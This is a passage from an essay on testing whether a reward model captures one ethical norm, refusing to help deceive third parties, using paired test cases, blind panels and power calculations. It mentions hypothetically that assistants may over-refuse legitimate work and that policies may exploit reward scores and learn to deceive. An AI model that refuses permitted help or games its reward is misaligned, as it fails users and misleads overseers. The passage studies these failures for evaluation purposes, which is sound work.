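Real results can be much worse. Campbell and Fiske reprint data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated their classmates' courtesy and honesty, and those classmates also took a word-association test meant to measure both traits. The children's ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74. Rated honesty correlated at 0.12 with honesty on the word-association test, slightly less than with courtesy on that test (0.14). Noise explains only part of the low correlation between the two honesty measures. Their reliabilities were 0.80 and 0.38,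 so they would have correlated at about 0.55 if they had measured exactly the same trait.

A researcher would struggle to fill in such a table for reward models because there are few independent ones to test. With Ghazaryan and Dönmez's 27 models, a correlation of 0.45 would have a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.71. But researchers often don't try to fill one in. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026) reviews five studies of AI preferences that used four kinds of test. In one kind, a model chooses between two described states of the world, and in another it collects points until a stated drawback makes it stop. Researchers had compared each kind only with itself, never with the others on the same models and outcomes.

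### From a score to its use

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argues that validity is a property of how people interpret and use a test's scores, not of the test itself. Calling a reward model "valid" is therefore incomplete without saying what its scores are taken to mean and how they will be used. The scores might be good enough to flag suspicious replies for human review but too easy to exploit when used to train a policy.

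Messick names two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out part of the quality it is meant to measure. A test of honesty would do this if it included false statements but no misleading true ones. Construct-irrelevant variance means that something other than the intended quality, such as tone, affects the scores.

He also includes the consequences of using a score, but a bad consequence counts against validity only when it comes from one of these threats. Suppose a developer trains an assistant not to help with deception. Swindlers may find it less useful, but that doesn't count against validity because the norm is meant to have that effect. It would count if the assistant refused to polish job applications from people with poor English because their phrasing resembles scam emails, since something irrelevant to deception would have affected the scores.

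A developer needs a way to choose among the many possible kinds of evidence. Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, proposes writing out every inference that leads from the score to the conclusion or action, then testing the most doubtful ones. Otherwise, he warns, people collect whatever evidence is easiest to get and treat it as a complete answer. For example, a developer with 50,000 held-out comparisons from the original annotators can measure how well the reward model predicts those annotators' judgements, but that result wouldn't show whether the judgements reflect the intended ethical norms.

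### A case for one narrow norm

Suppose a developer adopts the norm that the assistant must not help a user deceive someone outside the conversation for the user's gain, but may help the user persuade openly, however one-sidedly. To deceive someone here means to cause a false belief on purpose, whether with a false statement or a misleading true one. The developer then claims that the reward model scores replies that follow the norm above replies that break it, that it does so because of the annotators' labels, and that a policy trained on its scores follows the norm more often.

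The test cases need to isolate deception from everything else that could affect the scores. In one case, a user selling a car whose gearbox slips asks for an advertisement that will get the best price. Advertisement A says that the gearbox changes smoothly. Advertisement B says that it slips and that the price allows for it. The advertisements are equally long and cheerful. The norm rules out A, so B should score higher.

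The developer then changes only the request, so that a garage has just replaced the gearbox and it works well. Advertisement A is now true and persuasive, while B would put buyers off with a fault that doesn't exist. A should score higher. To see why this is useful, suppose each score is the sum of a part $n(x,y)$ that depends on how the reply fits the request and a part $b(y)$ that depends only on the reply's style:

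$$r(x,y) = n(x,y) + b(y)$$

Write $\Delta(x) = r(x,B) - r(x,A)$ for B's lead under request $x$. When the developer subtracts one lead from the other, $b(A)$ and $b(B)$ cancel:

$$\Delta(x_1) - \Delta(x_2) = [n(x_1,B) - n(x_1,A)] - [n(x_2,B) - n(x_2,A)]$$

A model that responded only to style would score the same advertisement higher both times and get exactly one of the two comparisons right. The developer should therefore count a case as correct only if the model gets both comparisons right. Guessing would then succeed 25% of the time, and responding only to style would never succeed.

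Advertisement A also contradicts what the user said about the slipping gearbox, so a reward model that penalised contradictions would still pass without any sensitivity to deception. Some cases should use true statements that mislead, such as "I have driven it to work every day this year" in an advertisement that never mentions the gearbox. Others should use false statements that deceive nobody, such as a car dealer's lie in a play, where a convincing lie should score higher than a confession that spoils the scene. A third group should use requests for open persuasion, to catch a reward model that simply favours refusals.

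The replies in these additional cases differ in more than one way, so the developer has to match their length and tone. The reply that follows the norm should be slightly longer in half of the cases and slightly firmer in half. People who haven't read the norm can check the matching, much as Ashkinaze and colleagues had people rate whether the surface features in their study were neutral.

A reference panel that hasn't seen the training annotators' instructions supplies the verdicts. Its members read the norm, practise on cases outside the test, and then mark each reply as following the norm, breaking it or not settled by it. They don't know the reward model's scores or which reply the developer expects to win. The designers judge a sample separately, in case the panel has understood the norm differently from the people who wrote it.

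To find out where a good result comes from, the developer has two groups of annotators label the same training pairs. The developer then trains reward models on each group's labels from two different base models, with several training runs for each of the four combinations. Another set of runs leaves out every comparison that involves deception.

Finally, the developer trains a policy on the reward model's scores and has the panel judge the trained policy's replies to new requests, mixed with replies from the policy before training. Policy training is a very intense form of coaching, and Cronbach and Meehl describe a similar check for coaching in schools. If coaching raises pupils' test results without improving their schoolwork, the test is a poor measure of what the school wants to teach.

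The limits in the table are only examples. A developer might reasonably choose others, but has to publish them before seeing any results.

| Threat | Test | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The norm is too vague to apply | Five panel members judge each case | Fewer than four agree on more than 20% of cases |
| Panel members are guessing | Some cases return after at least 20 others | More than 10% of repeated verdicts change |
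| Style decides the order | The same two replies under two requests | Both comparisons are right in fewer than 75% of cases |
| The model penalises contradiction instead of deception | Misleading true statements and harmless fictional lies | Accuracy is below 75% on either kind |
| The model favours refusals | Requests for open persuasion | A refusal outscores honest help in more than 10% of cases |
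| The result depends on one group of annotators | Labels from a second group | The groups' models differ more than models trained on random halves of the annotators |
| The result depends on the base model | The same labels on a second base model | The second model fails the tests of style, contradiction or refusal |
| The labels on deception taught the model nothing | Training without those comparisons | Accuracy stays the same |
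| Policy training undoes the norm | The panel judges replies from several stages of training | Deceptive replies or refusals of open persuasion become more common |

Some failures would narrow the claim without refuting it. If the reward model passed with only one base model, the developer could still claim that these labels work with that base model. If training without the comparisons on deception left accuracy unchanged, the scores might still follow the norm, but the developer couldn't attribute this to the annotators.

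### How many cases the test needs

A measured accuracy is an estimate, and its margin of error depends on the number of independent cases $n$. For an accuracy $p$, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this gives about 0.025, so the developer can place the true figure between roughly 77.5% and 82.5%.

| Independent cases | Margin at 80% accuracy (percentage points) |
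|---:|---:|
| 100 | 7.8 |
| 250 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 |
| 4,000 | 1.2 |

A result of 80% on 250 cases could therefore barely rule out a true accuracy of 75%. Each kind of case also has its own margin. If only 100 of the 1,000 cases used misleading true statements, the developer would know the accuracy on those to within about eight points.

Cases often aren't independent, because it is quicker to write ten versions of the car story than ten new stories. If results for versions of the same story correlate at 0.3, then 1,000 cases made from 100 stories contain only as much information as

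$$\frac{1{,}000}{1 + 9 \times 0.3} \approx 270$$

independent ones, and the margin grows to about 4.8 points. Adding a new story is worth far more than adding another version of an old one.

The policy check may need even more data, because deceptive replies could be rare. Suppose training reduces them from 2% of replies to 1%. The panel would need to judge about 2,300 replies from before training and another 2,300 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that change.

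### Without a ground truth in ethics

Construct validation was developed for problems like measuring conformity with an ethical norm, where one might object that there is no ground truth. Cronbach and Meehl recommend it wherever nobody accepts any single standard as fully adequate.

A measure can become more trustworthy than the judgements it was first checked against. People first judged heat by touch, and they found mercury thermometers plausible because the readings roughly matched what they felt. They came to trust thermometers over their own hands because the readings were steadier and fitted regular patterns, such as constant melting points. It would be rash to expect the same of a reward model, because ethics has no equivalent of melting points. When a reward model's scores conflict with the judgements of a careful panel, we have no independent reason to side with the model.

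The more modest case for the deception norm could show that scores follow a written rule as a panel applies it, whether or not the rule is right. Someone who thinks one-sided advertising is itself deceptive would reject the rule and therefore the panel's verdicts. Cronbach and Meehl discuss a similar disagreement about "aggressiveness", which one person limits to open assault and another extends to repressed hostility. Evidence that convinces one that a test works will convince the other that it doesn't. The critic of advertising could at least reuse the cases and scores with a new panel.

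The objection is strongest where people who accept the rule can't agree on what it requires. The first row of the table lists such disagreement as a failure, which seems right.

### Cost

Testing a finished reward model isn't especially expensive. If five people each judged 1,000 cases at two minutes per case and repeated a tenth of them, they would need about 183 hours, or $7,300 at $40 an hour, plus the cost of writing good cases. A second set of training labels would cost more. At the same speed and pay, one new label for each of 33,000 comparisons would take 1,100 hours and cost $44,000, before any computing costs for the extra reward models and the policy.

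Those sums are small for a large company with one norm, but not for a university group or a developer with a hundred norms. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) leaves open how evaluation designers should balance validity against constraints such as limited human ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that full coverage is expensive and don't know the least a developer can spend and still improve the data meaningfully.

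Kane's approach suggests an order for the tests. The paired car requests come early because there is good reason to suspect that reward models respond to style, and because the test requires no training. If the model fails, the developer can stop before paying for new labels. If it passes, the next cheapest check is to repeat the training with a second base model, since the labels already exist.

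A developer who stops partway can still publish the results but has to claim less. Passing the paired requests would support the claim that this reward model distinguishes deceptive advertisements from honest ones in matched cases, but not claims about where that ability came from or how a policy would behave.

### Judging only the policy

Users never see the reward model, so one could argue that only the policy's behaviour matters. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) gives this some support. It notes that a reward model that is accurate on familiar comparisons may not produce a well-aligned policy, and cites work recommending that developers also judge reward models by the policies they help to produce. For someone deciding whether to release a particular assistant, a thorough test of that assistant is more useful than any test of its reward model.

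But testing a policy is a poor way to find out what a reward model has learned. The policy might refuse to write the deceptive advertisement because it already refused before training. It might also have stayed so close to its starting point that it never produced such advertisements during training, even if the reward model would score them highly. Another developer who trained a different policy for longer on the same reward model could get a much worse result.

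Developers also use reward models to filter data, choose between candidate replies and evaluate other systems. A good result for one policy is weak evidence that the reward model is suitable for these uses. If the policy does help with deception, the developer can't tell from its behaviour alone whether to rewrite the instructions, hire other annotators or change the base model. The comparisons between annotator groups and base models are meant to show which change is needed.

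### What developers have published

Developers have published parts of such a case. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT's reward models on judgements from annotators outside the training group, and Bai and colleagues tested theirs on comparisons researchers wrote to probe helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In neither paper did the researchers test a single written norm using all three of a blind reference panel, a second base model and a trained policy. It is unclear whether any developer has published a full case elsewhere.

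Outsiders would find it hard to build this kind of validity case from public data. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms for their analysis because the more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items, reworded questions or timing records it required. In those datasets, the same person rarely rates the same output twice.
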